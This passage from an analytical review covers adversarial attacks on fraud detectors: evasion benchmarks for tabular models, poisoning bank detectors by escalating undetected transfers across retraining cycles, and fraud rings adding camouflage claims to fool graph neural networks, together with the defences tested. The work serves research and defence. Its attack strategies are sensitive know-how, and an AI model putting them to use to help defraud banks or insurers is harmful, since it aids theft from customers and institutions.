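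On IEEE-CIS, the same calculation gives about 198 flips with repair and only 4 with the mask, which here removed the fields the attack relied on. Zeng and colleagues conclude that the danger depends on how much the fields an attacker can change overlap with those useful to the model. This agrees with the idea from the FRAUD-RLA experiments that detectors should rely more on features the fraudster can't control.

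The figure of 4.3 depends on the accuracy of the mask, though. Many IEEE-CIS fields are opaque internal features, so the researchers had to judge which ones a fraudster could influence. They describe their mask as conservative. A fraudster who could influence more fields than they assumed would do better.

### Three defences

The next table gives PR-AUC under attack with repair and a mask, except for the European cards, where the attack was unrestricted.

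| Dataset | No defence | Adversarial training | Clipping | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club | 0.105 | 0.316 | 0.105 | 0.108 |
| IEEE-CIS | 0.412 | 0.453 | 0.367 | 0.030 |
| Sparkov | 0.501 | 0.577 | 0.326 | 0.093 |
| European cards | 0.598 | 0.580 | 0.572 | 0.794 |

Adversarial training made a large difference on Lending Club and a modest one on IEEE-CIS and Sparkov, where the mask had already weakened the attack. On Lending Club, the adversarially trained network surprisingly scored higher under attack (0.316) than the ordinary network did without one (0.308). One possible reason is that the attack uses each record's true label to choose the direction in which to change it, and a network trained on such records might learn to recognise the change. Testing the trained network against a different attack would help to settle this, but Zeng and colleagues report no such test.

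Clipping replaces any numerical value more than three standard deviations from the average with the value at that limit. It was unlikely to stop an attack that moves each field by at most a tenth of a standard deviation. It also caps genuine extremes, such as unusually large payments, which probably explains why it made results worse on IEEE-CIS and Sparkov.

The ensemble did very badly on the three datasets with rules. The reason is unclear, since one of its three members is the neural network that scored 0.412 on IEEE-CIS. CAPGD can't attack the XGBoost member, and the paper doesn't report which attack produced the ensemble's scores, so the ensemble may have been tested with a stronger attack than the neural network was.

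### How a real fraudster differs

A fraudster wants a fraudulent payment to look legitimate, but FraudBench also counts legitimate payments that the attack makes look fraudulent. The researchers kept a tenth of each dataset and tested on a fifth of that, so the IEEE-CIS test set had about 11,800 payments, of which only about 410 were fraudulent. Some of the 93.7 feasible flips may therefore have been honest payments turned into false positives, and the paper doesn't report how many. The PR-AUC has the same problem, because the attack can push honest records up the ranking as well as fraudulent ones down, whereas a thief can't control other people's payments.

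Changing a payment by a tenth of a standard deviation uses as much of the attack's budget as changing any other numerical field by that amount, regardless of what each change would cost a criminal. The budget also rules out some of the easiest changes. A category such as "Visa" is stored as a 1 or a 0, and the attack can move it by only 0.1, so the repair step always restores the original category. In the Sparkov data, the attack could therefore never switch to a different type of shop, which a fraudster with a stolen card can do at will. FraudBench thus gives the attacker too much power in some ways and too little in others.

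Three runs are also too few for the European card data. The test set contains about ten frauds, so moving one of them up or down the ranking can change the score a lot. The PR-AUC without an attack was 0.683, with a standard deviation of 0.189 between runs, so the ensemble's win on this dataset is weak evidence that it performs better.

Finally, FraudBench does not account for time. It splits the records at random, so a model can train on payments made after the ones it is tested on. It also treats each record as independent and never retrains the model as customers' habits change.

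An older study, *Adversarial training for tabular data with attack propagation* (Melo, Bravo and colleagues, 2023), avoids several of these problems. The researchers worked at the fraud-detection company Feedzai and used about 34 million real online card payments. They trained on the first ten weeks of data, validated on the next four and tested on the last six. Their attacks altered only fraudulent payments, and they updated the aggregated features to match each change. If a card's payments over the past hour totalled 1,200 and the attack cut the latest one from 100 to 50, the software also cut the total to 1,150.

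They also scored the difficulty of each change in points, based on interviews with experts. Faking a location scored 4 points, changing the amount up to 26, and switching to a new card 49. They call the points illustrative, but at least a new card scores higher than a false location. Adversarial training prevented a performance loss of about 30% under moderate attacks, but reduced performance on ordinary data by 4% to 7%. Outsiders can't repeat the experiment because the data is private, whereas anyone can check or improve FraudBench.

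### CAPGD, MOEVA and CAA

FraudBench's low starting figure on Lending Club is partly due to its version of CAPGD. *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) introduced the attack with a repair step that recalculated any field a rule defines by a formula. The original attack also subtracted a penalty for each broken rule, in proportion to how badly the record broke it, and halved its step size when it stopped making progress. FraudBench's unrestricted and filtered tests leave out the rules, so the 3.7 flips come from a weaker attack than the one available to testers since 2024.

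The same study combined CAPGD with MOEVA, which keeps a population of altered records, mutates and recombines them, and favours those that fool the model, stay close to the original and obey the rules. MOEVA does not need the model's gradients, so it also works on tree models such as XGBoost, but it is slow. The combined attack, called CAA, tries CAPGD first and uses MOEVA only on the records where CAPGD fails.

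Simonetto and colleagues attacked only the class an attacker would want to escape, such as loans the model should refuse, and counted an invalid record as a failed attack. Without an attack, one of their Lending Club models correctly refused 69.5% of those loans. An older attack, CPGD, did not change that figure, so the model would have looked perfectly robust if CPGD had been the only test. CAPGD reduced the figure to 27.1% and CAA reduced it to 7.9%.

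### Adversarial training on other models

FraudBench tried adversarial training on one type of neural network. *TabularBench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) compared five types on five datasets, using more than 200 models. It also found that testing with impossible attacks is misleading, because among models with ordinary training, resistance to unrestricted attacks showed no relationship with resistance to attacks that obeyed the rules. The table shows the share of bad Lending Club loans that each type refused without an attack and under CAA.

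| Type of network | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 69.5% / 7.9% | 73.9% / 70.3% |
| RLN | 68.3% / 0.0% | 69.5% / 63.0% |
| VIME | 67.0% / 2.4% | 65.5% / 10.4% |
| STG | 66.4% / 53.6% | 15.6% / 12.1% |
| TabNet | 67.4% / 0.4% | 0.0% / 0.0% |

Adversarial training helped TabTransformer a great deal, but it left TabNet refusing no bad loans and made STG, which had been the most robust type, nearly useless. A bank can't assume that adversarial training will help its own model just because it helped another in FraudBench. The percentages also leave out false positives, so a model that refused every applicant would score 100%.

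TabularBench has no tree models, but *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues, 2025) tested them. Under CAA, the share of bad loans that XGBoost refused fell from 67.9% to 10.3%, while a random forest's fell from 64.6% to 27.5%. So a feasible attack can defeat XGBoost on loan data, at least with white-box access and a larger budget than FraudBench's.

The paper mainly studied tabular foundation models, a newer kind of model that includes TabPFN and TabICL and is already trained on large numbers of synthetic tables. A bank would supply a few thousand of its own labelled records, called the context, along with a new case, and the model would classify the case without further training. Under CAA, TabPFN's refusal rate fell from 59.7% to 9.0% and TabICL's from 59.6% to 10.2%, ending close to XGBoost's. Retraining TabPFN on attack examples raised its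 rate under attack to only 12.0%. Adding correctly labelled attack examples to the context raised it to 41.2%, with little change in performance on ordinary loans.

Evidence is mixed on whether these models are more fragile than XGBoost. In *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), TabPFN outscored XGBoost on average under eight kinds of disturbance across 49 datasets, but only by 0.014 to 0.046, and it was already ahead by 0.026 on clean data. Those disturbances also differ from CAA, which searches for the worst feasible change to each record.

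### Random noise and partial credit

A model can also fail because it is sensitive to any change, and FraudBench has no check for this. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (Nassiri, Challa and colleagues, 2026) includes one, comparing its evasion attack with random noise of the same maximum size, or budget. The tests used records of network traffic and let the attack alter every field. On one dataset, the attack's success rate against TabICL was 35 percentage points higher than that of noise at the smallest budget but less than 1 point higher at the largest, where almost any change of that size would have made the model misclassify a record. Against XGBoost on another dataset, the attack succeeded 64.7% of the time at the largest budget and noise 26.1%, so a good part of the attack's success there came from choosing the right direction of change.

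*Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (Silva, Maia and colleagues, 2026) describes AURORA, a testing tool that instead gives unrealistic records less weight. An altered record counts in full up to a set distance from the original. Beyond that its weight falls, reaching a tenth at twice that distance, and broken category rules add to the distance. This is useful for records that are merely unlikely, but less suitable for impossible ones, because they still count for something. AURORA's validity rules also check each field only on its own, so it would accept the loan of 9,500 with an instalment of 332.14.

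## Poisoning a bank's fraud detector through retraining

FraudBench never retrains its models, but banks do, and an unreported fraud is labelled as a legitimate payment in the training data. An attacker can therefore poison the data without accessing the database.

In *Fraud Detection Under Siege* (2023), Paladini, Monti and colleagues built an attack that exploits this weakness. They describe their work as the first study of poisoning in fraud detection. The sums they report are dated, since the transfers come from the same years as those in the 2020 evasion experiment. The weakness itself depends less on the type of model than on the bank retraining on fraud that it missed and nobody reported.

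### A limit that moves

As a simplified example, suppose a bank flags any transfer above three times the mean of the customer's last 20 accepted transfers. One customer has always sent €100, so the limit is €300. A thief takes over the account and each time sends the most the rule allows.

| Fraud | Amount sent | New mean | New limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | €300.00 | €110.00 | €330.00 |
| Second | €330.00 | €121.50 | €364.50 |
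| Third | €364.50 | €134.73 | €404.18 |

Each fraud pushes an old €100 transfer out of the calculation. After *n* frauds, up to 20, the limit is 100 + 200 × 1.15ⁿ euros. Twenty frauds in a row would raise the limit to about €3,370 and earn the thief about €22,500.

Genuine transfers slow the rise in the limit. If frauds make up a steady share *f* of the transfers and the customer keeps sending €100, the limit levels off at 300(1 − f)/(1 − 3f) euros. This is €386 if one transfer in ten is fraudulent and €900 if one in four is. If one in three or more are fraudulent, the limit never levels off.

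An accepted fraud can make a machine-learning detector drift in two ways. It immediately enters the customer's history and changes the aggregated features of the next payment, as in the toy rule. At the next retraining, it also enters the training data labelled "legitimate" and may change the model itself, as if the bank had changed the "three times" in the rule.

### The attack

The simulated attacker controls the online banking of 30 customers and, as in the 2020 experiment, tests transfers on a surrogate model trained on the bank's older data. In the first round, the attacker sends transfers that match each victim's usual amounts and times. If the surrogate flags a transfer, the attacker lowers the amount and tries again, giving up when the amount is too small to be worth stealing. The attacker then waits for the bank to retrain its detector, sends more and larger transfers, and repeats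 this for two months. As soon as the detector flags one fraud, the bank freezes that victim's account.

Paladini and colleagues tried three strategies, which differ in how quickly the attacker gets greedier from one round to the next.

| Strategy | Increase in amount | Maximum increase | Increase in number of transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 75% | €2,500 | 40% |
| Medium | 125% | €4,000 | 33% |
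| Greedy | 175% | €5,000 | 25% |

The bank retrained its detector either every week or every two weeks. All the attackers could see at least some of their victims' past transfers. The black-box attacker knew nothing about the detector and guessed that the bank retrained it every two weeks. The grey-box attacker knew the features and the retraining schedule. The white-box attacker knew everything and used an exact copy of the detector as the surrogate.

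The six detectors were the same types as in the 2020 evasion experiment, except that a support vector machine (SVM), which draws a boundary between two classes, replaced Banksealer. Their false positive rates were high, between 4.4% and 9.4%. Most of the frauds in their training data were again synthetic.

### What the attacker took

The table shows the total stolen from the 30 victims, in thousands of euros, averaged across the three strategies, when the detector is retrained every two weeks. The figures without a defence are calculated from the published results. The defence is described later in this section.

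| Detector | Black-box | Black-box, with defence | White-box | White-box, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active learning | 53 | 49 | 274 | 207 |
| Random forest | 55 | 4 | 294 | 89 |
| XGBoost | 187 | 1 | 424 | 102 |
| Logistic regression | 256 | 63 | 673 | 295 |
| Neural network | 267 | 114 | 502 | 326 |
| SVM | 291 | 25 | 920 | 247 |

Without the defence, no detector caught the white-box attacker, whose best result was €1,029,231 against the SVM, or about €34,000 per victim. In the black-box and grey-box cases, the average theft ranged from €41,995 to €388,342, depending on the detector and strategy. Knowing the features and the schedule gave attackers no consistent advantage, much as in the 2020 experiment.

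According to the paper's summary, these less-informed attacks "were detected between 55% and 91% of the time". These figures are the share of victims for whom the detector flagged at least one fraud, and the lowest figure in the detailed results is 53%. Detection often came late. In the €41,995 case, the random forest eventually protected 89% of the victims, but half of the frauds it caught came more than 16 days into the attack.

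### How much of this was poisoning?

The published rates imply that a typical black-box or grey-box attack put between 55 and 115 frauds into the data as legitimate payments, and a white-box attack put in between about 100 and 200. The dataset had about 476,000 transactions, so these frauds made up between 0.01% and 0.04% of it.

So few records are unlikely to have changed the model much, but the experiment can't show whether they did, because Paladini and colleagues did not also run the attack against a detector that never retrained. The attacker may have stolen some of the money through plain evasion and some through the changes in the victims' histories. The amount stolen grew by between 21% and 128% a week on average, but the attacker was also trying to steal more each time.

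Weekly and two-weekly retraining gave similar results, which suggests that retraining was not the main cause of the losses. The exception was the neural network under white-box attack, where losses were between €729,000 and €914,000 with weekly retraining, almost double those with the slower schedule. The number of attack rounds could also explain this difference, because weekly retraining gives the attacker twice as many.

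Small amounts of stray fraud in the training data may do little harm. *Feature-Context Consistency* (2026) tested a graph-based detector that learns from records assumed to be legitimate. Mixing in 0.8% fraud did not reduce detection, while 10% cut detection of one kind of attack from 80.5% to 39%. On a second dataset, even 10% made no real difference. However, those frauds were not chosen to mislead the model. In an e-commerce experiment described in Help Net Security's *How data manipulation could be used to trick fraud detection algorithms* (2021), creating one blind spot took far fewer poisoned records than degrading the whole detector. A bank attacker wants a blind spot around a few accounts, so a small effect on the model is plausible, although the Milan experiment did not isolate it.

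### Why removing outliers doesn't help

Data sanitisation means removing suspicious records before training. In *Detection of Adversarial Training Examples in Poisoning Attacks through Anomaly Detection* (2018), Paudice, Muñoz-González and colleagues proposed doing this with an outlier detector built from a small set of trusted data. The detector discards training records that lie too far from the trusted ones.

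Filtering the training data works if the poisoned transfers look unusual. But the bank attacker bases them on the victim's habits and discards any that the surrogate model flags as suspicious. If a customer's transfers range from €50 to €400, a fraudulent transfer of €300 is well within that range. A filter strict enough to remove it would also remove many genuine payments, leaving fewer examples in the training data of honest customers doing something slightly unusual.

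Paladini and colleagues tested two filters of this kind and found no consistent benefit. In the black-box case, average losses for the random forest rose by 25% with one filter and 46% with the other. They attribute such swings to the random choice of victims. That explanation is reasonable, but it means differences this large can arise by chance even after averaging, which matters when judging their own defence.

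### Training on simulated frauds

The defence relies on what the thief can't imitate. A thief can copy a customer's usual amounts and times, but the money has to go to a different account, and the connection usually comes from a different device.

At each retraining, the bank first trains the model as usual. It then picks random legitimate transfers, keeps the amount and time, and changes details such as the payee's account, the network address and the SMS confirmation. It tests the model on these simulated frauds, adds the ones it misses to the training data, labelled as fraud, and retrains. The simulated share of the training frauds ranged from 10% for XGBoost to 50% for the SVM.

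According to the paper's introduction, this reduced average losses by 31.89% to 95.55% when the attacker had limited knowledge. The detailed results vary more widely. With retraining every two weeks, losses fell by 12.84% to 100%, except in one case with the active-learning detector, where they rose by 31.89%. Against a white-box attacker, they fell by 18.12% to 84.26%. With weekly retraining, losses rose in a few more cases with the active-learning detector, by up to 38.70%. The large reductions for XGBoost, the random forest and the SVM are convincing. Most of the active-learning results, good and bad, are within the range that a different draw of victims might produce.

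Standard adversarial training with image-style attacks helped much less, although the researchers could test it only on the neural network. Average losses rose by 13% in the black-box case and fell by 4% and 6% in the other two.

The new defence mostly worked by catching the first theft. Once a fraud got through, later ones could still escalate. Against the defended SVM, the greedy grey-box attacker's takings grew by 256% a week, compared with 83% without the defence, but the attacker still stole 68% less in total because so few victims were left.

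The defence raised false positives by 13.37% to 82.72% in relative terms, depending on the model. A bank with a 5% false positive rate wrongly flags 5,000 of every 100,000 legitimate transfers, and the defence would add about 670 to 4,100 more. The upper figure also depends on the researchers' decision to rule out any setting that more than doubled false positives. A bank with a tighter limit would have to use fewer simulated frauds and might get less protection.

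The defence will probably work less well in practice for two other reasons. The researchers chose its settings using frauds from their own white-box attacks, which a real bank wouldn't have. They also simulated only thieves who log in from their own device. Malware that redirects a payment from the customer's device would leave the network address unchanged, which would remove one of the clues the model had learned to use.

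### Better surrogates

Two master's theses from the Politecnico di Milano developed the attack further. Ventura's *Improving Poisoning Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems* (2021–22) used a surrogate that combined several models. With full knowledge and a conservative strategy, the attacker took between about €975,000 and more than €2.5 million from 15 victims through transfers within Italy. Transfers abroad, which look more suspicious, brought in only €70,000 to €175,000. Raising only the transfer amounts worked better than raising the number of transfers, especially when the bank retrained every two weeks.

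Biarese's *AdvBench* (2022–23) compared two ways of designing the poison. Gradient-based attacks follow the slope of the surrogate's score, as CAPGD does. Decision-based attacks use only the surrogate's decision, testing changes to see whether they alter it. The gradient-based attacks stole far less money, except when the attacker knew everything about the detector, although the transfers they did submit were more likely to evade it.

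Biarese attributes the difference in money stolen to less accurate surrogates. They were probably less accurate because gradient attacks can't use XGBoost, the surrogate in the 2023 study. An attacker with full knowledge no longer has to guess. A bank whose detector resists the gradient methods common in academic tests may therefore still be vulnerable to a patient thief using trial and error.

### When customers complain late

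In the 2023 experiment, customers never notice missing money and report it to the bank, so only the detector can protect them. Complaints would limit the damage, but they take time.

In *TRIDENT-Seq*, Han, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured how long fraud reports took to reach the payments company Ant International. Among payments from April and May 2026 that had been reported as fraud by late October, 65.5% were reported within 30 days, 85.7% within 60 and 93.9% within 90. If bank customers were similarly slow, about a third of these frauds would be treated as legitimate in two fortnightly retrainings before anyone complained. But most victims would complain before a two-month attack was over, and the bank could then freeze the account and correct the labels on the earlier thefts. The experiment therefore probably overstates how much an attacker could steal over the full two months, especially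 in the white-box case.

*Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) puts the label delay at several days for most card payments but months to years for insurance claims, so a wrong label on a claim can stay in the training data through many more retrainings. Some fraud is never labelled at all, and in one of two incidents studied in *Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (2026), labels covered only about 10% of the fraud.

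A bank could train only on payments old enough for most complaints to have come in. If complaints arrived at the same pace as at Ant, a 30-day wait would still miss about a third of them, and a 90-day wait about 6%. Tittelfitz (2023) points out in *FPR Estimation for Fraud Detection in the Presence of Class-Conditional Label Noise* that waiting also discards the newest data, which is valuable when fraudsters keep changing their methods. Waiting also doesn't stop a payment from changing the customer's history as soon as the bank accepts it.

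Missed frauds can do harm even if they don't corrupt the model's training. Tittelfitz, who worked on fraud prevention at Amazon, found that the company's models were generally robust to wrong labels in training, but the same errors distorted the choice of threshold. Suppose 100,000 test payments are labelled legitimate, but 100 of them are missed frauds. If the model flags 300 honest payments and 90 of the missed frauds at a given threshold, the apparent false positive rate is 0.39%, although the true rate is 0.30%. A bank that wants to stay at 0.30% would raise the threshold and let more fraud through. In Tittelfitz's experiments, wrong labels inflated the apparent rate by as much as 190%.

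One remedy is to relabel as fraud any "legitimate" payment that the model scores as very risky. Tittelfitz proved that, when the overall fraud rate is known, this underestimates the false positive rate by more than any comparable correction method would. Training many small models on separate slices of the data and having them vote on the labels worked better. Neither method is likely to find much of the poison in the Milan experiment, because the attacker chose those frauds for their low risk scores.

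### False reports of fraud

An attacker can also poison the model in the opposite direction by making legitimate payments and reporting them as fraud. The model might then flag more legitimate payments that resemble them. The survey *When AI Meets Wall Street* (2026) cites an experiment on insurance claims in which randomly flipping 5% of the labels cut recall from 88% to 47%.

No outsider could flip 5% of a bank's labels, which would mean changing 5,000 in a batch of 100,000 payments. But fraud is so rare that far fewer false reports could matter. If the batch contains 200 real frauds, 100 false reports would affect only 0.1% of the payments but make up a third of the fraud labels.

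Newer models that learn from few labels could be more vulnerable to poisoning. One of Ant's models learned to recognise fraud in a wallet business from 76 labelled cases, after training on millions of unlabelled payment histories. Ten false reports would be a large addition to those 76, though Han and colleagues did not test the effect of false reports.

Each false report requires an account and may prompt an investigation, and a pattern of them would link the attacker's accounts. Tittelfitz also expects legitimate transactions wrongly labelled as fraud to be less common than missed frauds, because honest customers challenge the wrong labels. That check is weaker when the account holder made the false report, since only the payee has a reason to object.

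### How often to retrain

Retraining less often gives customer complaints more time to arrive and gives the attacker fewer retraining rounds to exploit, but it leaves the bank with an older model while ordinary fraud changes. According to *When to Retrain* (2026), companies commonly retrain on a fixed schedule, partly because there is little evidence about when other approaches work better. The weekly and two-weekly results from Milan don't show whether retraining less often is better overall, because the study didn't include customer complaints or longer intervals.

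A fixed schedule is also easy to exploit once an attacker knows it. Varying the date would make it harder to time each round, although the black-box attacker did well enough with a guess. A cap on how much a customer's normal spending can rise between reviews would address the escalation more directly. In the toy rule, a fixed ceiling of €500 would hold every fraud from the sixth onwards at €500, though it would not stop the thief. Without the ceiling, the twentieth fraud would be about €2,950. The bank would need another way to check honest payments above the ceiling.

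### Has anyone done this to a bank?

There seems to be no well-sourced public account of anyone deliberately poisoning a deployed bank fraud detector. Some blogs claim it has happened but give no evidence. The documented poisoning cases involve other systems, such as the spam filter and malware service in NIST's taxonomy. Tittelfitz says that fraudsters may create and abandon accounts to "poison" a dataset, but gives no confirmed case.

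The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that banks are safe. A successful poisoning attack would look like a series of ordinary missed frauds, and a bank that discovered one would have little reason to publish it. Research is also scarce, with only a handful of studies of adversarial attacks on card-fraud detectors by 2025, according to Lunghi and colleagues. For each fraud that a customer reported late, a bank could check for poisoning by removing that fraud and any related payments from the old training data, retraining the model, and testing whether it would have caught the thefts that followed.

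## Fraud rings against a medical-insurance claims detector

Five claims for back pain may look ordinary individually but suspicious together if they all came from one doctor, through one agent, in the same fortnight. To catch such patterns, some fraud detectors treat claims as a graph, in which each claim is a node and links join claims that have something in common. A graph neural network (GNN) then classifies each claim partly by the claims linked to it. *ML-Driven Approaches to Combat Medicare Fraud* (2025) describes a study that represented data from Medicare, the US public health insurance programme, as a graph of providers, patients and services. In that study, GNNs detected fraud better than traditional models.

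Unlike the bank thieves in the earlier experiments, who could change only their own transfers, a fraud ring can also file extra claims to change what surrounds the ones it wants to hide. Choi, Kim and Whang (2025), in *Unveiling the Threat of Fraud Gangs to Graph Neural Networks*, built such an attack, MonTi, and tested it on a real insurer's claims.

### A four-claim example

Suppose a simple detector gives each claim a suspicion value based on its details, averages that with the values of the claims linked to it, and flags the claim if the average is 0.5 or more. Claims A and B are fraudulent and linked to each other. The ring then files two innocent-looking claims, C and D.

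| Claim | Own value | Before C and D | C and D linked only to A | All four linked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (fraud) | 0.9 | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| B (fraud) | 0.7 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| C (added) | 0.1 | – | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| D (added) | 0.1 | – | 0.50 | 0.45 |

If the ring links C and D only to A, the detector passes A but still flags B, and it now flags C and D too because they are linked to A. If all four are linked, it flags none of them. The ring therefore has to plan its claims together, including the links between the fake ones.

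A real GNN uses many attributes per claim and learns how to weight them. It also usually repeats the averaging step, so a claim's score reflects its neighbours' neighbours too.

Some GNNs are designed to cope with fraudsters who surround themselves with honest-looking neighbours, a tactic researchers have known about for years. CARE-GNN and PC-GNN favour neighbours that resemble the claim in question. In the example, such a detector might leave C and D out of A's average, which would then stay at 0.80. GAGA, another fraud-specific detector, groups neighbours by their known labels and summarises each group separately. New claims have no label yet, so they dilute the known frauds less.

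### How MonTi plans the fake claims

MonTi looks for the set of additions that leaves the fewest of the ring's claims flagged:

minimise Σ 1[f(G′, t) = fraud] over all t in T, subject to |V| ≤ Δ and |E| ≤ η

*T* is the ring's set of fraudulent claims, *G′* is the graph after the additions, and *f* is the detector. The term in square brackets is 1 for each claim the detector still flags. *V* is the set of fake claims and *E* is the set of new links. Δ and η limit the sizes of these sets.

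For the insurer's data, the maximum number of fake claims a ring can add, Δ, is a fifth of the total number of claims in the ring or directly linked to it. A ring with 90 such claims can therefore add up to 18 fake ones. The fake claims can average at most seven new links each, about half the average for the whole graph, so this ring can add up to 126 links. For rings with unusually many neighbours, Δ is capped at the value for an average-sized neighbourhood.

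The attacker trains a surrogate graph neural network, then uses it to pick up to 128 existing claims near the ring that might be worth linking to. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, processes these claims together with the ring's claims and the blank fake claims. It outputs the attributes of every fake claim and a score for every possible new link. Each fake claim gets one link to a claim in the ring, and the remaining links go where the scores are highest.

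Most earlier methods add fake nodes one at a time and give each the same number of links. In the four-claim example, such a method would have to settle C's details before creating D. MonTi creates all the fake nodes at once and can give some many more links than others.

Once the surrogate detector classifies a claim as legitimate, MonTi's training objective gives no further reward for making that claim look more legitimate. Many of the ring's claims may therefore pass only narrowly, which could make the attack less likely to work on a different detector.

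### What got past the insurer's detectors

An anonymous insurer supplied 122,792 claims with 912,833 links between them. It had identified 1,264 of the claims, about 1%, as fraudulent, and its experts helped sort these into 380 target groups, each representing a ring. The insurer let the researchers publish almost nothing else about the data, not even what a link represents.

The table shows the percentage of the rings' fraudulent claims that each detector passed as legitimate. In the "same type" column, the surrogate had the same design as the detector. In the last column, the surrogate was always a GCN, a basic kind of GNN.

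| Detector | Before attack | Same type of surrogate | GCN surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 27.72% | 99.47% | 99.47% |
| GraphSAGE | 13.70% | 60.97% | – |
| GAT | 16.75% | 100.00% | – |
| CARE-GNN | 16.42% | 26.80% | 18.63% |
| PC-GNN | 16.17% | 20.64% | 19.78% |
| GAGA | 15.68% | 35.03% | 27.25% |

The first three are general-purpose GNNs, and two of them became almost useless. The fraud-specific detectors were much more resistant. With a GCN surrogate, the attack hid only about 2 more of every 100 fraudulent claims from CARE-GNN and about 12 more from GAGA. GraphSAGE had better results than CARE-GNN before the attack, so an insurer choosing between them on those results would have picked the far more vulnerable model.

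Even the last column probably overstates what an attacker could achieve. Choi and colleagues call their setting black-box, but it is closer to grey-box because the surrogates learned from the same labelled claims as the detectors, and in the "same type" tests the two models differed only in their random starting values. The models also had access to the test claims and their links during training, though not to the labels, whereas a real insurer's detector would have to score claims that were not in its training data.

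The attack hardly affected anyone else's claims. Before and after it, CARE-GNN misclassified 0.52% of the other test claims and GAGA misclassified 0.42%. An insurer that monitored only its overall error rate would have missed the attack.

### Why reviews and news were easier to attack

Choi and colleagues also tested MonTi on 45,900 Yelp reviews and on 16,488 news articles connected through the Twitter users who shared them, again using a GCN as the surrogate. The fraud-specific detectors often failed on these datasets.

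| Detector | Fake news missed, before / after | Fake reviews missed, before / after |
|---|---|---|
| CARE-GNN | 48.02% / 88.40% | 29.79% / 55.59% |
| PC-GNN | 55.62% / 89.36% | 59.13% / 94.21% |
| GAGA | 21.68% / 41.34% | 28.00% / 29.63% |

Some of these detectors performed poorly even before the attack, particularly PC-GNN, which missed over half of the fake items. But CARE-GNN's miss rate nearly doubled on reviews and barely changed on claims.

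One likely reason is that an attacker can't adjust the insurer's data as finely. Each attribute of a claim is either present or absent, whereas the attributes of reviews and articles are numbers that software can change slightly. The news attacks were also larger, averaging 52 fake articles and 2,356 links, compared with 19 fake claims and 130 links in the insurance attacks.

In the news data, the attack also worked better for larger groups. It raised CARE-GNN's miss rate from 48% to 59% for groups with at most 10 articles in and around them, and from 55% to 99% for groups with more than 1,000. The larger groups could add more fakes, so the experiment can't separate the effect of a group's size from the effect of a bigger attack. Either way, the modest results on the insurer's small rings may not hold for a large one.

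A simpler version of the attack gave the fake articles attributes copied from randomly chosen real ones and used MonTi only to choose the links. CARE-GNN still missed 78% of the fake news, but GAGA missed 26%, only 4 points more than without an attack. Copying attributes from real claims would also help a ring avoid combinations that couldn't occur in a real claim, which MonTi doesn't check for.

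### What the ring would have to know and pay

MonTi's attacker can see the entire graph and some of the labels. This is fairly realistic on a social network. The survey *Graph-based Fake Account Detection* (2025) describes an attack that trained its surrogate model on publicly available account details and connections. An insurer's claims are private, so an outsider would need an accomplice at the insurer or a data breach to see them.

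A dishonest clinic would already know some of the relevant data, including its own patients' claims and which ones the insurer paid. The claims nearest the ring matter most to the attack. *Navigating the Black Box* (2025) defines a stricter test that is closer to the clinic's position. In this test, the attacker learns the labels of only a small subset of nodes, none of them targets. Nobody has reported how MonTi performs against claims detectors under that restriction.

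The clinic would still have to guess how the insurer links claims, and it might not be able to choose each link. If the insurer links claims that share a doctor, a fake claim naming a doctor is linked to all of that doctor's claims, not just the seven that suit the ring.

MonTi also assumes that fake claims cost nothing up to the limit. The rings in the test averaged 5.5 fraudulent claims. Based on the GCN-surrogate results, a ring that added 19 fakes would need roughly 5 of them for each extra fraudulent claim it got past the GCN, 30 for GAGA and 150 for CARE-GNN. These figures are rough because 19 is the average for all the rings, not only those in the test. Even so, the attack looks worthwhile only against the GCN, unless fake claims cost very little.

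Each fake claim filed as camouflage needs a policy and a patient, real or invented, and probably a cooperative doctor. It also gives investigators another way to trace the ring, because the links that lower the fraud score remain in the insurer's records. But the insurer might pay some of these claims, which would help cover the cost of the camouflage.

Choi and colleagues don't report how many of the fake claims the detectors flagged, which is the biggest gap in the experiment. In the four-claim example, a badly linked fake looked suspicious even though its own details were innocent. In *JANUS*, Zhang, Pei and colleagues (2025) argue that attacks using added nodes depend heavily on those nodes blending in, and they designed their attack to match both the details of individual nodes and the wider patterns of the graph. MonTi limits the number of fakes and links but doesn't otherwise require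 them to look normal.

### Billing incentives

People in health care were shaping claims to suit insurers long before anyone built MonTi. Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* that this made medicine a likely place for attacks on models. Doctors and hospitals want to maximise what insurers pay, insurers want to minimise it, and insurers increasingly use machine learning to assess codes that doctors and hospitals write themselves.

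The best-known abuse is upcoding, which means billing for a related but more expensive service than the one performed. A subtler example involves metabolic syndrome, a cluster of conditions that includes high blood pressure. According to Finlayson and colleagues, the Endocrine Society's website advised doctors not to bill for metabolic syndrome in patients with obesity, because insurers were likely to refuse the combination. It suggested billing for the specific conditions instead, which gets the patient covered using only true codes.

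This legal workaround is closer to an evasion attack than a lot of upcoding is, because the doctor chooses the codes based on how the insurer's system responds to them. Upcoding raises the bill whether or not a model checks the claim, although software could combine upcoding with evasion by searching for expensive codes that a fraud detector won't flag.

Altered images can serve the same purpose. Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018) fooled three medical image classifiers. One had classified a mole as benign with more than 99% confidence. After the researchers added noise too faint for a person to see, it classified the same mole as malignant with 100% confidence. If an insurer used such a classifier to decide whether to pay for removing moles, a dishonest clinic could add this kind of noise to get paid for removing benign ones. *Adversarial AI in Insurance* (Luciano, Cattaneo and Kenett,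 2023) mentions a similar demonstration in which a slightly altered X-ray would have brought a patient a larger payout.

In 2019, Finlayson and colleagues knew of no advanced attack of this kind in real health care. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 supports their account of the incentives more than their prediction. *Time-to-Event Estimation with Unreliably Reported Events in Medicare Health Plan Payment* (2026) cites several studies of upcoding and a July 2025 CNBC report that the insurer UnitedHealth said it was cooperating with US Justice Department investigations into its Medicare billing. The investigations don't establish wrongdoing, and they concerned billing practices, not attacks on a model. Insurers can also be claimants, though, because Medicare pays private plans more for members with more serious diagnoses.

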